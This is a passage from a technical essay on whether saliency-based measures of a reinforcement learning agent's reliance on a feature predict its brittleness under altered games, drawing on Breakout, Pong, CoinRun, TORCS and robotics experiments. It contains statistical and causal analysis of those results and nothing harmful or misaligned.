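Blüml and colleagues also recoloured the bricks in Breakout, using agents unconnected with Beylier and colleagues' experiment. Four of their six types of pixel-based agent are value-based: DQN and three of its descendants, C51, i-DQN and MDQN. C51 estimates a distribution of returns, as QR-DQN does; i-DQN learns a sequence of value estimates, each serving as the target for the next; and MDQN adds a term to the reward to make training more stable. The other two types are PPO and IMPALA, a policy-gradient method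 designed for training on many machines at once.

The researchers turned all the bricks red in one version of the game and the paddle and ball red in another. The table gives the interquartile mean score over 30 games, with its 95% confidence interval in brackets, and the percentage change from the ordinary score.

| Agent | Ordinary game | All bricks red | Change | Paddle and ball red | Change |
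|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 123 (85 to 178) | 144 (91 to 215) | +17% | 4 (2 to 6) | −97% |
| C51 | 41 (27 to 64) | 23 (12 to 37) | −44% | 2 (1 to 3) | −95% |
| i-DQN | 259 (219 to 295) | 103 (63 to 173) | −60% | 8 (7 to 10) | −97% |
| MDQN | 284 (202 to 349) | 261 (176 to 331) | −8% | 15 (11 to 19) | −95% |
| PPO | 391 (366 to 409) | 413 (396 to 424) | +6% | 4 (3 to 6) | −99% |
| IMPALA | 303 (245 to 350) | 247 (175 to 322) | −18% | 76 (59 to 121) | −75% |

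In the red-brick column, only i-DQN's change is clearly more than chance. Taking a 95% interval as roughly four standard errors wide, i-DQN's loss is more than four standard errors from zero, while none of the other five changes reaches two. Recolouring may well have lowered C51's performance, but its original score of 41 points was already poor, and its two intervals overlap.

Blüml and colleagues' PPO agent that receives only binary masks cannot detect the colour change, yet its score rose from 259 to 278 when the bricks turned red. This 7% rise is presumably due to chance, and PPO's 6% gain and MDQN's 8% loss are about the same size.

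These results suggest that value-based training alone does not make an agent depend on the bricks' colour. Recolouring the bricks changed the four value-based agents' scores by anything from a 60% loss to a 17% gain. The DQN agent, whose counterpart's score collapsed in Beylier and colleagues' experiment, did not get measurably worse, as its confidence intervals for the original and recoloured versions largely overlap.

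The two largest losses, for i-DQN and C51, are both in value-based agents, but this adds very little support to the pattern that Beylier and colleagues found. Of the 15 possible pairs of agents, 6 consist entirely of value-based agents, so if two of the six agents were brittle for unrelated reasons, both would be value-based 40% of the time by chance.

PPO is the most consistent case. Its agents kept their scores in both experiments when the bricks changed colour, but lost 99% of their score when the paddle and ball turned red. PPO's robustness is therefore specific to the bricks. The prediction implies this, since every Breakout agent has to track the ball and paddle.

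The paddle and ball results also partly answer the objection that some agents are just more fragile than others. PPO lost more than IMPALA when the paddle and ball turned red, and their intervals are far apart, so PPO is not the sturdiest agent overall. With red bricks, IMPALA lost 18% and PPO gained 6%. General fragility cannot explain such a reversal, but IMPALA's loss with red bricks is small enough to be chance. A few hundred more games with each agent would show whether the reversal is real for these agents.

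Comparing the other agents is less useful because they all scored between 2 and 15 points with the red paddle and ball, so the difference between a 95% and a 97% loss means little.

### Why the two experiments may disagree

Blüml and colleagues did not measure attention shares, so nobody knows whether their DQN agent relied on the bricks. It may have coped with the recolouring because its brick share was low, which would fit the prediction. The agents also differed in training code and settings. The researchers trained PPO themselves, took DQN, C51 and MDQN from one public collection, and found i-DQN and IMPALA elsewhere. Differences between agents in the table therefore reflect more than the learning rule.

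The two PPO results may also come from different networks. In their main text, Blüml and colleagues list PPO among the agents that use the standard Atari network, which is similar to the one Beylier and colleagues used, but in their appendix they describe an encoder like IMPALA's. If the appendix is right, the encoder alone is unlikely to explain why IMPALA kept a quarter of its score with a red paddle and ball while PPO kept only 1%.

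The recolouring was also different. In ordinary Breakout, the rows of bricks have different colours, one of which is already red, so turning every brick red changes some rows less than others. It also removes the differences between rows, which could matter to an agent that uses them to tell how many points a brick is worth. Recolouring the bricks white would be a very different alteration from recolouring them red, since white has a grey level of 255 and pure red has 76.

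Blüml and colleagues report Breakout scores only for red, although their toolkit, HackAtari, offers four other fixed colours. Its list of alterations, *Modifications*, also includes bricks that take a new random colour in every game or at every step. Testing the same agents on all five fixed colours would show whether the DQN agent is robust to recoloured bricks in general or only to red ones.

Measuring the brick shares would require no new training, since at least the DQN, C51, MDQN, i-DQN and IMPALA agents are publicly available. If reliance predicts brittleness, the i-DQN agent should have a large share on the bricks and the DQN agent a much smaller one. If the DQN agent's share were about 60%, it would be a clear example of an agent that relies on the bricks and still plays normally when their colour changes.

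## Cases where reliance and brittleness come apart

Blüml and colleagues' DQN agent, which kept its score when the bricks were red, is only a possible exception to the prediction. In other games, researchers know more about why the prediction failed. An agent may use an object for an unexpected purpose, lose points by ignoring one, or have a substitute for one. Sometimes the reliance score is the wrong kind of measure for predicting damage.

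### Pong and the opponent's paddle

*Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia et al., 2024) presents saliency maps for agents that easily beat the built-in Pong opponent. The maps highlighted the ball and both paddles, which a person would also look at. A reader could easily conclude that the agent follows the ball to return it and watches the opponent to aim past it.

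The researchers then made the opponent invisible without changing how it played, and the agents' scores fell to about the level of random play. The agents mostly failed to return the ball. If they had used the opponent only for aiming, they would have won fewer points but still returned the ball.

The opponent's program moves its paddle up when the ball is above it and down when the ball is below, so the paddle's height is a good estimate of the ball's height. Delfosse and colleagues let a random player play for 100,000 frames and recorded both heights every ten frames. The heights had a Pearson correlation of 99.6% and rank correlations of 99.5% (Spearman) and 96.4% (Kendall). An agent can therefore put its own paddle in roughly the right place by copying the opponent's. The researchers suggest that the opponent's paddle is also a more dependable cue than the ball because the ball flickers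 on the screen.

This shortcut was discovered in a different kind of agent, whose policy is a decision tree over named quantities such as the distance between two objects. In one Pong state, the agent chose its move from the vertical distance between the paddles and largely ignored the ball. Deep networks don't have a decision tree to inspect, so the evidence that they use the same shortcut comes from testing them in altered games.

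The prediction technically succeeded here, since the maps marked the opponent as important and hiding it badly hurt the agent's performance. But the explanation of how the agent used the opponent was wrong. A saliency map scores the importance of the opponent's paddle without showing what the agent uses it for, and the two possible uses imply very different drops in performance when the paddle is hidden.

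Hiding the opponent is an imperfect test because the agents had never trained on a screen with one paddle, and they might have failed simply because it was unfamiliar. The lazy-opponent version of the game partly addresses this problem by keeping both paddles on the screen. The opponent stands still while the ball travels toward the agent, so its paddle no longer indicates where the ball is when the agent has to return it. Agents retrained without the opponent in their input could still play, so the ball alone is enough to play by.

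Blüml and colleagues tested six types of agent on this version. The last column gives the change in each agent's advantage over random play.

| Agent | Ordinary Pong | Lazy opponent | Corrected change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 | −0.86 |
| C51 | 5 | −13 | −0.70 |
| i-DQN | 19 | −18 | −0.93 |
| MDQN | 20 | −16 | −0.89 |
| PPO | 18 | −15 | −0.85 |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 | −0.10 |

A Pong game ends when one side has 21 points, so a score of −15 means losing 21 to 6. Five of the six agents went from winning to losing badly. IMPALA kept winning, and it may not have got worse, since its 95% confidence intervals (7 to 11 before the change, 1 to 10 after) overlap.

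Blüml and colleagues suggest that IMPALA's robustness comes from its correction for slightly outdated experience, its distributed data collection and its smoother policy updates, but they did not test these explanations. Its network design could also contribute, though the PPO agents may have had a similar one. The researchers also had to evaluate IMPALA on a separate machine with different software, which could have affected the comparison. General robustness is a poor explanation, because IMPALA lost more than half of its performance on 10 of the 15 games in the human comparison. In Kangaroo without enemies, its score fell from 6,244 to 0.

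Perhaps IMPALA never learned the shortcut. Its modest score in ordinary Pong would fit that, but C51 scored even lower and still collapsed. There is no measurement of how much IMPALA relies on the opponent's paddle. It is an exception to the prediction only if it follows the paddle rather than the ball, in which case it must have some way of compensating.

### CoinRun and the ignored coin

By contrast, the CoinRun agents make little or no use of the coin, the object that matters most. *CoinRun* (2023) reports a repeat of the moved-coin test with an agent trained on 100,000 generated levels, which got the coin in 59.13% of the altered levels. A baseline that ignores the screen and cycles through moving right, jumping right, and moving down and to the right got it 55.50% of the time.

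Even the gap of 3.63 percentage points might have nothing to do with the coin, because the trained agent had also learned to avoid monsters and lava, and it got stuck less often. In one level, it kept jumping against the right-hand wall while the coin was visible behind it.

If an agent takes the same route wherever the coin is, how much its performance drops when the coin is moved depends mostly on how often the coin still lies along that route. This frequency is a property of the levels, so no measurement of the agent's network on ordinary frames would reveal it.

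Placing the coin at random in a few training levels prevents the failure, and so can varying its position within a small region. In the *Goal Misgeneralization* replication, agents trained with coins scattered over the rightmost 20% of the level learned to reach coins anywhere in the level. Presumably, even a short distance between the coin and the wall made running right an unreliable strategy.

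An agent can also miss an important feature because its network never learned to represent it. In *Predictive Objectives Discard Exogenous Control-Relevant Features*, Pendharkar (2026) studied networks trained without reward to predict their own later representations of a scene. Each image was 12 by 12 pixels, with a corner patch in one of two states. The right action depended entirely on this patch, but the network could not predict the patch because it changed at random.

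Pendharkar then checked whether a simple linear classifier could recover the state of the patch from the network's representation. It was right 51% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Making the representation much larger barely helped. Also training the network with reward labels raised the accuracy to 100%, and labelling only 2% of the steps raised it to 77%.

Reward labels worked in this case because the reward depended only on the patch. The CoinRun agents received rewards throughout training and still ignored the coin, because the coin was always at the end of the level. The two failures would also appear at different times. An agent that cannot detect Pendharkar's patch can only guess, so it would do badly before anyone altered anything, while a CoinRun agent does well until someone moves the coin.

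### Using a feature and coping without it

If two inputs carry the same information, an agent may use both and survive the loss of one. Pong can illustrate this with some invented agents. Suppose an agent moves its paddle to the height

h = w × (opponent's paddle height) + (1 − w) × (ball height)

where w is the agent's reliance on the opponent. As in Song and colleagues' linear model, any mixture of the two cues works in ordinary play. If the opponent's paddle is d pixels away from the ball's height, the agent's paddle ends up w × d pixels off. Delfosse and colleagues give the paddle's height as 16 pixels, so the agent still returns the ball if the error is at most 8 (ignoring the size of the ball).

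An agent with w = 1 misses once the opponent is more than 8 pixels out of place. With w = 0.5 the limit is 16 pixels, and with w = 0.2 it is 40. The damage therefore doesn't grow smoothly with reliance. An agent with w = 0.5 misses no balls when the opponent is 15 pixels off and misses every ball when it is 20 pixels off. IMPALA could conceivably have a small w, though nobody has checked.

Other agents might use one cue and switch to the second only when the first is missing. They would cope with a hidden opponent but not with a lazy one, because they would not switch while the misleading paddle was still visible. The deep Pong agents that Delfosse and colleagues tested do not seem to have this backup, since hiding the opponent was enough to ruin their play.

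Redundancy also makes reliance harder to measure. If an agent has two cues and needs only one, it fails badly only when both are removed. Measuring reliance by the damage from removing one cue at a time would therefore make both look unimportant.

Two agents trained in the same way may differ in how much they rely on a feature. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved in *The Attribution Impossibility* that when a prediction model's inputs are correlated, no ranking of them can at once accurately describe each individual model, stay the same when the model is retrained, and put every input in order. When two inputs are interchangeable, retraining with a different random seed can reverse their order half the time. The researchers found unstable rankings in 68% of the 77 public datasets they surveyed.

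Caraker and colleagues' remedy is to average the importance scores over many retrained models. The averages are stable, but they give interchangeable inputs equal scores, which could mislead someone trying to predict brittleness. If half of a group of Pong agents followed the ball and half followed the opponent, the average would show equal reliance on both, even though no agent in the group relied on them equally. Caraker and colleagues did not study game agents, and the ball and the opponent's paddle are not perfectly interchangeable. Still, an experimenter should measure reliance in the same agents that play the altered game and report the results for each one.

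#### Racing programs with two blocked sensors

With neural networks, reliance has to be estimated. Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018), in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, produced agents whose reliance anyone can read. They trained a neural network to drive in TORCS, a car-racing simulator, and then searched for a short program that imitated it. Both had access to 29 sensors. One of the programs calculates acceleration from only two of them, engine speed (RPM) and the car's position relative to the middle of the track:

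acceleration = 3.97 × (T − RPM) + 0.01 × (sum of the last five values of T − RPM) + 48.79 × (previous RPM − current RPM)

T is a target engine speed. It is 0.44 when the car is almost exactly in the middle of the track and 0.40 otherwise.

The researchers made these two sensors return an empty reading with a fixed probability. They chose these sensors because they knew the programs depended on them. The table shows how far each driver got before crashing.

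| Track | Chance of an empty reading | Program | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CG-Speedway-1 | 50% | 1,976 m | 21 m |
| CG-Speedway-1 | 90% | 200 m | 17 m |
| Aalborg | 50% | 1,477 m | 71 m |
| Aalborg | 90% | 287 m | 20 m |

The formula explains part of the programs' resilience. The program always uses the position sensor to set its acceleration, but the sensor only switches T between 0.40 and 0.44, so a wrong reading changes the acceleration by only about 0.16. Losing the engine speed is more serious. If an empty reading counts as zero, the last term jumps by about 21 when the reading vanishes and by the same amount in the other direction when it returns. But the simulator limits acceleration to a fixed range, so the worst outcome is a moment at one extreme and then a moment at the other. A missing position reading probably matters more for steering, which also depends on that sensor.

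The programs also drove more cautiously. On CG-Speedway-1, the program took about 62 seconds per lap and the network took 54. The network's steering varied more than four times as much. A slower car with smoother steering has more time to recover from a bad reading. Verma and colleagues did not run an experiment to separate these explanations.

This is weaker evidence against the prediction than the distances suggest. With the two sensors blocked, the programs did much better than the network, but they still crashed, whereas they could finish a race with intact sensors. Nobody measured how much the network relied on the two sensors, so it may have depended on them just as heavily as the programs did. The network also seems to have been fragile in general, since it crashed every time on four tracks that neither driver had trained on, while the programs completed all four. Blocking two other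 sensors as a control would have helped show whether the network was sensitive to these two in particular or to any missing reading.

The experiment does show that an agent that uses few inputs is not necessarily fragile when those inputs fail. The damage depends both on whether the agent uses the sensor and on what it does with a bad reading.

#### Inputs that cancel out

An agent can also cope because the alteration changes two inputs in ways that cancel. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, give a minimal example in which a model has to find Y from two inputs. The first input is X₁ = Y − X₂, and the second, X₂, has no connection with Y. The best model simply adds them:

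X₁ + X₂ = (Y − X₂) + X₂ = Y

X₂ is a suppressor variable. It contains no information about Y on its own, but the model can't remove the unwanted part of X₁ without it. Both inputs have a weight of 1, so a gradient map assigns them equal importance. Haufe and colleagues report that LRP and Shapley-based methods also assign importance to suppressors.

Suppose an agent in a scrolling game calculates an enemy's true position, Y, by adding the enemy's position on the screen, X₁, to the distance the camera has scrolled, X₂. If Y = 5 and X₂ = 2, then X₁ = 3 and the agent correctly calculates 3 + 2 = 5. If the experimenter edits the game to move the camera to 4, the enemy's position on the screen becomes 1, and the agent still gets 5. If the experimenter instead changes only the camera reading that the agent receives to 4, the agent calculates 3 + 4 = 7.

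The agent relies equally on the camera reading in both experiments, but it performs worse only in the second. A researcher who edits the game would conclude that the saliency map was wrong, while one who edits the input would think it was right.

### What attribution scores leave open

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022; published in *PNAS* in 2024), Bilodeau and colleagues proved that some widely used reliance scores can be useless for predicting the effect of altering a feature, even when the researcher computes them perfectly.

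The theorems concern methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores for all the features add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over a baseline set of comparison inputs. It is linear if the scores for a sum of two models are the sums of their separate scores. Two popular methods, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, have both properties. SHAP is based on Shapley values, a way of dividing credit among the members of a team. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a baseline input to the actual one.

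The difficulty arises even in a model with only one input. Suppose that input is the shade of the bricks, which can be A, B or C. The bricks are currently shade A, and the baseline weights the three shades equally. Because there is only one input, completeness requires its score to equal the output for A minus the average output across the three shades.

| Model | Output for A | Output for B | Output for C | Average | Score for the shade |
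|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 8 | 4 | 0 |

Recolouring the bricks from A to B doesn't change model 1's output but reduces model 2's from 6 to 0, although both models have a reliance score of 2. Models 3 and 4 both have a score of zero, which suggests no reliance, yet model 4's output also falls to 0. Any rule that predicts sensitivity from the score alone must make the same prediction for models 1 and 2. If it correctly flags model 2 as sensitive, it wrongly flags model 1 too, so it does no better than chance on this pair.

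The same construction works with thousands of inputs, as in real networks. If a model adds up a separate function of each input, SHAP and Integrated Gradients give each input the score its function would get alone, so the scores can miss each function's behaviour in the same way.

#### When the theorems apply

The example depends on shade C, because its output can be whatever keeps the average at 4. Without C in the baseline, the score would be exactly half the difference between the outputs for A and B, and we could use it to answer the question. The theorems therefore require a baseline that extends beyond the change of interest and a class of models flexible enough to behave one way near the current input and another way elsewhere. Neural networks easily meet the second condition.

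The conclusion is that, in the worst case, scores can do no better than guessing when the researcher knows nothing else about the model. It doesn't establish how often this happens with networks that people train, and the scores may work much better for trained Atari agents than for model 4.

The theorems also don't directly cover the attention shares from Breakout, because the version of LRP that Beylier and colleagues used drops negative contributions and so isn't linear. For the model x₁ − x₂ with x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, a linear method with a baseline of zero would score the inputs 3 and −1, but this version of LRP gives the whole output of 2 to x₁ and nothing to x₂. Falling outside the theorems is not much of an advantage here, since the method gives x₂ a score of zero even though changing x₂ changes the output.

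The underlying difficulty also applies to LRP, because its maps come only from ordinary frames. Gradients are not complete, so the theorems don't apply to them either, but they describe only the effects of tiny changes to the input.

#### Asking the network directly

Bilodeau and colleagues propose deciding exactly what one wants to know and then testing the model on it repeatedly. For Breakout, one might ask how often the agent would choose a different action if the bricks changed from shade A to shade B. An experimenter could take 200 ordinary frames, recolour the bricks in each, and run both versions through the network. If the action changes in 30 frames, the estimate is 15%, give or take about 5 percentage points. This requires no theory of attribution, and the theorems do not apply because the experimenter has observed the network's response to shade B.

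The direct test solves the problem by using the alteration itself, but the original aim was to predict an agent's response to an alteration from its ordinary play. Even if the share of actions changed by the alteration predicted the lost points well, we would learn little about whether reliance on ordinary frames predicts brittleness.

### Telling the cases apart

Several of these cases look the same in a table of attention shares and score losses. When an agent has a low attention share for a feature but a large loss when the feature is altered, it might be ignoring something it needs, or the measure might have missed something it uses. Recording the agent's actions usually shows which explanation is right. An agent that ignores the feature keeps behaving the same way, as a CoinRun agent does wherever the coin is, whereas an agent that uses the feature starts to behave differently.

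A further test for CoinRun is to move the image of the coin and leave the reward at the end of the level. An agent that ignores the coin should score as well as before, while one that pursues it should go to the wrong place.

A high share with little or no loss is harder to interpret. The agent might have a substitute for the altered feature, the effects of the alteration might cancel out, or the share might be misleading.

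| Possible explanation | Extra test | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Another input carries the same information | Alter the two inputs separately, then together | Small losses separately, a large loss together |
| The alteration cancels out | Edit only the agent's input, leaving the game alone | The agent now makes errors |
| The share is misleading | Run altered frames through the network | The chosen actions hardly change |

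The last test is not decisive by itself, because an agent with a good substitute would also keep choosing the same actions. The experimenter should therefore look for substitutes first. This is easy in Pong, where the ball and the opponent's paddle are the obvious pair, but a game with dozens of correlated objects could require testing a great many combinations.

A high share followed by a large loss is consistent with the prediction, but when the opponent in Pong is hidden, the agent may lose because the strange screen confuses it. To find out what the agent uses the opponent for, an experimenter could displace the opponent's paddle by 10, 20 and 30 pixels while the ball is moving toward the agent. If the agent's paddle ends up 5, 10 and 15 pixels off in the same direction, the agent is using the opponent to locate the ball, with a w of about 0.5. An agent that is merely confused should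 miss in both directions.

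## When the test supports a causal conclusion

When an agent that relies on the bricks collapses after they change colour, a researcher could draw three conclusions:

- The harm claim: altering the bricks lowered this agent's score.
- The reliance claim: the score fell because the agent relied on the bricks.
- The remedy claim: agents trained to rely less on the bricks would be more robust.

The harm claim is the easiest to establish, and it doesn't imply either of the others. If every change in the middle of the screen confuses the agent, the harm claim is true but the reliance claim is false. The remedy claim can fail even when the reliance claim is true, because an agent trained to use the bricks less might depend on the score display instead. Even if a remedy works, lower reliance may not be the reason, because the same training may also make the network steadier in general, and that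 steadiness may protect the agent.

### A causal graph of the test

In a causal graph, arrows run from causes to their effects. The graph for this test has two paths:

training method → reliance → damage

training method → other traits → damage

Damage is the score an agent loses when the feature changes. The training method includes the algorithm, its settings, the training levels and the random seed. The other traits include the agent's skill, how cautiously it plays, and how strongly its network reacts to unfamiliar screens.

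*ReCCoVER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2022) uses the standard notation do(A = v) for an intervention that sets the variable A to the value v. The intervention removes every arrow into A in the causal graph and leaves the arrows out of A in place. Recolouring the game's bricks is an intervention of this kind. The same agent plays both versions, so its training, reliance and other traits are fixed, and any difference in score must come from the alteration or from chance. With enough games, this comparison establishes the harm claim.

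Comparing QR-DQN with PPO is an intervention on the training method, which affects both reliance and the agents' other traits. Either could produce the difference in damage, so the comparison is confounded. A control alteration makes general fragility a less likely explanation, but it can't rule out a trait that matters only when the bricks change.

The ideal test of the remedy claim would set reliance itself to different levels in otherwise identical agents. Nobody has a dial for that, so researchers change something else that moves reliance, such as a setting of the algorithm. Economists call such a lever an instrumental variable. If it affects damage only through reliance, then:

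effect of reliance on damage = (effect of lever on damage) / (effect of lever on reliance)

Suppose, with invented losses, that a setting raises the bricks' attention share from 25% to 60% and increases the loss from 0.20 to 0.90. Each percentage point of attention then seems to add 0.70 / 35 = 0.02 to the loss. But if 0.42 of the extra loss came through other traits, only 0.28 came through reliance, and the true effect is 0.28 / 35 = 0.008 per point. The simple ratio would be two and a half times too high, and we couldn't detect the error from the two measured effects alone.

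| Design | What the experimenter changes | What it can support |
|---|---|---|
| One agent plays the ordinary and altered games | The feature | The harm claim |
| Agents from different algorithms play both games | The training method | The reliance claim, weakly, because other traits differ too |
| Agents from one algorithm train with different settings | A setting that moves reliance | A remedy based on that setting, but the reliance claim only if the setting has no other route to damage |
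| Agents train without the feature in their input | Reliance, which becomes zero | A remedy for tasks that agents can learn without the feature |

### Changing the size of the replay buffer

The best Atari example of such a lever is the replay buffer that DQN and QR-DQN learn from. Beylier and colleagues suspected that it strengthens the influence of rare but informative events, such as particular patterns of bricks. They trained both kinds of agent on Breakout with buffers of 100, 1,000, 100,000 and 1,000,000 steps, then measured the agents' scores, the bricks' attention share, and how far the scores fell when the bricks changed.

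In the DQN agents, the bricks' share rose from about 25% with small buffers to about 60% with large ones. Among agents with similar scores, those with smaller buffers were also more robust to altered bricks. The learning rule and the network were the same throughout, so this is much better evidence than the comparison of DQN with PPO. It supports trying a smaller buffer if the bricks might change.

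It is less certain whether the smaller buffer helps by reducing reliance. With the DQN settings that Beylier and colleagues list, the agent learns from 32 stored steps after every four steps of play, so it uses each step about 32 / 4 = 8 times before the step drops out, whatever the size of the buffer. Buffer size does change how old and how varied the experience is. At the usual four frames per step and 60 frames per second, 100 steps cover about seven seconds of play and a million steps cover more than 18 hours. An agent with the smallest buffer learns from nearly identical screens, while one with the largest also learns from games it played when it was much weaker, with many different layouts of bricks.

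That difference could affect damage by changing how strongly the network reacts to any unfamiliar shade, how accurately it estimates future rewards, or how reliably it tracks the ball. Some of these effects might work against the observed result, since we would normally expect more varied experience to make an agent more robust.

Testing a control alteration at every buffer size would help separate the explanations. If agents with small buffers also cope better with changes unrelated to the bricks, the buffer is probably affecting general fragility. Recolouring the score display and wall would be too mild, because DQN agents with a buffer of 100,000 already lost almost nothing under it, which leaves no room for improvement. Slightly changing the shade of the ball would be more useful.

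The buffer had a weaker effect on robustness in QR-DQN, and Beylier and colleagues suggest that other factors contribute to the algorithm's sensitivity to the bricks. This is a problem for the reliance claim in particular, because QR-DQN's collapse at a score of about 400 is the best evidence for it in the main experiment.

There were also only three agents for each combination of algorithm and buffer size. Six agents can be assigned to two buffer sizes, three to each, in 20 ways. Chance alone would therefore make all three agents with one buffer size lose less than all three with the other, in the predicted direction, one time in 20. A test that uses only the order of the losses can't give a stronger result than that with two groups of three. A test for a trend across all 12 DQN agents could be much stronger, but Beylier and colleagues report averages and standard deviations for this experiment,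 not a test.

### Removing the opponent from a Pong agent's input

An agent can't rely on a feature it never receives, so deleting the feature from the input sets reliance to zero. The decision-tree agents that Delfosse and colleagues built receive a list of objects instead of pixels, which makes deletion easy. The researchers deleted the opponent from the list and trained new agents. These averaged 17.5 in ordinary Pong over three training seeds, compared with 17.2 for agents with the full list, and they could still play when the opponent was invisible.

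The new agents' success against an invisible opponent is partly guaranteed. Their input never included the opponent, and it plays the same way whether or not it appears on the screen, so their scores with it hidden could differ from those in the ordinary game only by chance. This would be true whatever had caused the original agents to fail, even if they were simply confused by a screen with one paddle. Removing the opponent from the input is a sound remedy for this alteration, but the new agents' success is not evidence for the reliance claim.

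The score in ordinary Pong is more informative because it could easily have fallen but didn't, so removing the shortcut does little or no harm to performance there. The comparison doesn't perfectly isolate the shortcut's effect, since Delfosse and colleagues also deleted the objects' colours, several calculated quantities and two redundant actions.

They also tried leaving the opponent in the input and giving agents an extra reward for keeping their paddle level with the ball. This made winning shots more frequent early in training, about one every 820 steps instead of one every 2,230. They report that the resulting agents did not rely on the opponent, but give no figures. This would test the remedy claim better than deleting the input, because hiding the opponent could still hurt these agents. But the extra reward also speeds up learning, so a fair test would compare agents of equal skill.

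### Training with moving buttons

Varying a feature during training is another way to change how much agents rely on it. Beylier and colleagues did this with a simulated human arm that has 26 muscles and five joints. The agent has four seconds to press whichever of four buttons matches the colour on a display. It receives images of the scene and proprioception, the readings from its own joints and muscles.

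When the buttons stayed in the same places, the agents paid more attention to proprioception than to vision. They could look at the display to find out which button to press, then reach for its usual position without looking at it. Beylier and colleagues compare this to muscle memory. They trained another group of agents while randomly shifting the buttons by 10 cm, and after 50 million steps these agents paid more attention to the buttons than the first group did. The difference was 1.31 standard deviations (p = 0.009, ten agents per group).

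The paper calls the comparison a paired t-test, which would be wrong for two groups of separately trained agents. But an unpaired test with ten agents per group gives t = 1.31 × √(10/2) ≈ 2.93 and p ≈ 0.009, so the researchers seem to have run the right test and misnamed it. When they repeated the measurement with gradient saliency, average attention to the buttons was again higher, but they describe the test as inconclusive, with a p-value above 0.01. The increase is probably real, but its apparent strength depends on the saliency method.

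For the causal question, a more serious gap is that Beylier and colleagues report no test of the agents trained with fixed buttons on moved ones:

| | Score with fixed buttons | Score with moving buttons |
|---|---|---|
| **Trained with fixed buttons** | 76.4 | not reported |
| **Trained with moving buttons** | not reported | −4.5 |

The experiment therefore supports the conclusion that training method affects reliance, but it doesn't test whether reliance affects damage. The agents trained with fixed buttons would probably miss buttons that had moved. Running the trained agents in the other environment would test this prediction without any new training.

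The agents trained with moving buttons scored low, which makes the comparison harder. They hadn't learned the task well, so they had little performance to lose. Shifts of 2 or 3 cm might produce two competent groups.

This example also complicates the claim that lower reliance on a feature makes agents more robust. That can only be true of a feature the agent could do without. If the task requires the information that the feature carries, lower reliance on it may cause the failure. To cope with moved buttons, an agent should rely more on its view of the buttons and less on their remembered positions. Similarly, in CoinRun, placing the coin at random in a few training levels made agents rely on it more, and their performance fell less when it moved.

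### Agents that see very little

If reliance on irrelevant features causes brittleness, an agent that can use only a few features should be harder to disturb. Tang, Nguyen and Ha (2020), in *Neuroevolution of Self-Interpretable Agents*, built an agent of this kind, called AttentionAgent. It divides each 96 by 96 image into 529 overlapping patches and scores them with self-attention, the mechanism used in language models (unlike the attention shares measured with saliency maps). With X as a table of the patches, each described by 147 numbers, and two small learned matrices W₁ and W₂, it calculates:

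A = softmax(XW₁(XW₂)ᵀ / √147)

The softmax makes each row of A sum to 1, so each patch distributes a total weight of 1 among all 529 patches. The agent selects the ten patches that receive the most total weight and passes only their positions, not their contents, to the part that chooses actions.

Tang and colleagues trained the agent to drive around a track and then altered the scenery. They compared it with PPO, with a large network evolved by a genetic algorithm, and with a "world model" agent that acts on a compressed description of the whole screen.

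| Agent | Ordinary score | Colours changed | Black bars at the sides | Red blob added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttentionAgent | 914 | 866 (−5%) | 900 (−2%) | 898 (−2%) |
| PPO | 865 | 505 (−42%) | 615 (−29%) | 855 (−1%) |
| Genetic algorithm | 859 | 442 (−49%) | 675 (−21%) | 833 (−3%) |
| World model | 901 | 655 (−27%) | 166 (−82%) | 446 (−50%) |

AttentionAgent was clearly more robust than PPO overall, although PPO handled the blob just as well. But limited vision was only one of several differences between the agents. AttentionAgent has 3,667 adjustable parameters where PPO has 445,955, it has a memory, and it was trained with an evolutionary algorithm instead of gradient descent. Any of these could affect how it handles a new screen.

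The choice of alterations also favoured AttentionAgent. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their changes were "catered to attention-based methods" and left the objects of interest alone. In this test's terms, they ran control alterations without a target alteration. They say AttentionAgent might do as badly as other agents, or worse, if someone altered the objects it attends to. When they added a fake lane beside the real one, the agent crossed over and drove on the fake lane.

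The agent also failed when moving video replaced the grass, and it scored −58 when random noise replaced the grass. This happens because of how it selects patches. The controller receives only the positions of the ten highest-ranked patches, but the agent ranks all 529, so a change anywhere in the image can affect which ones are selected. With a noisy background, all the selected patches were noise. The agent as a whole is therefore sensitive to much more of the screen than its ten patches suggest.

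An experiment could vary the number of patches an agent sees and keep the rest of the design fixed. Tang and colleagues did this only for agents trained from scratch on the noisy track, where scores rose from 452 with five patches to 577 with ten and 660 with twenty. The more relevant experiment would train agents with different numbers of patches on the ordinary track and then change the colours.

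#### A robot controller and its broken sensors

A similar argument appears in robotics. In *AnyMorph*, Trabucco, Phielipp and Berseth (2022) trained a single network to control up to 32 simulated bodies, including walkers, hoppers and humanoids, then replaced a growing fraction of the sensor readings with random noise. Across the whole range of noise, AnyMorph kept more of its reward than two earlier controllers on all eight sets of bodies, including the hoppers, on which it had started out worse than one of them.

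Trabucco and colleagues hypothesize that AnyMorph is robust because it ignores many sensors. In one trial with a humanoid, its attention weights were close to zero for most sensors. But their method of breaking sensors makes the hypothesis hard to test, because they ranked the sensors by how much AnyMorph attended to them and broke the least attended ones first.

That order gives AnyMorph an advantage. Suppose AnyMorph and its rival each depended on a different half of the sensors. Breaking the half that AnyMorph ignores would make only the rival fail, and breaking the other half first would reverse the result. It would be fairer to break sensors at random or to follow each controller's own ranking. To test the hypothesis, the researchers could also break AnyMorph's most attended sensors first. If AnyMorph is robust because it ignores the other sensors, its performance should then collapse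 quickly.

### Training on chosen subsets of features

Gajcin and Dusparic instead ask how to tell whether an agent fails because of harmful reliance on a feature or because the alteration makes the task impossible. Their method, ReCCoVER, trains a single network to follow many policies, each with access to a different subset of the features. At the start of each training episode, the program picks a subset at random and blanks out the other features. The network's input also indicates which features are available.

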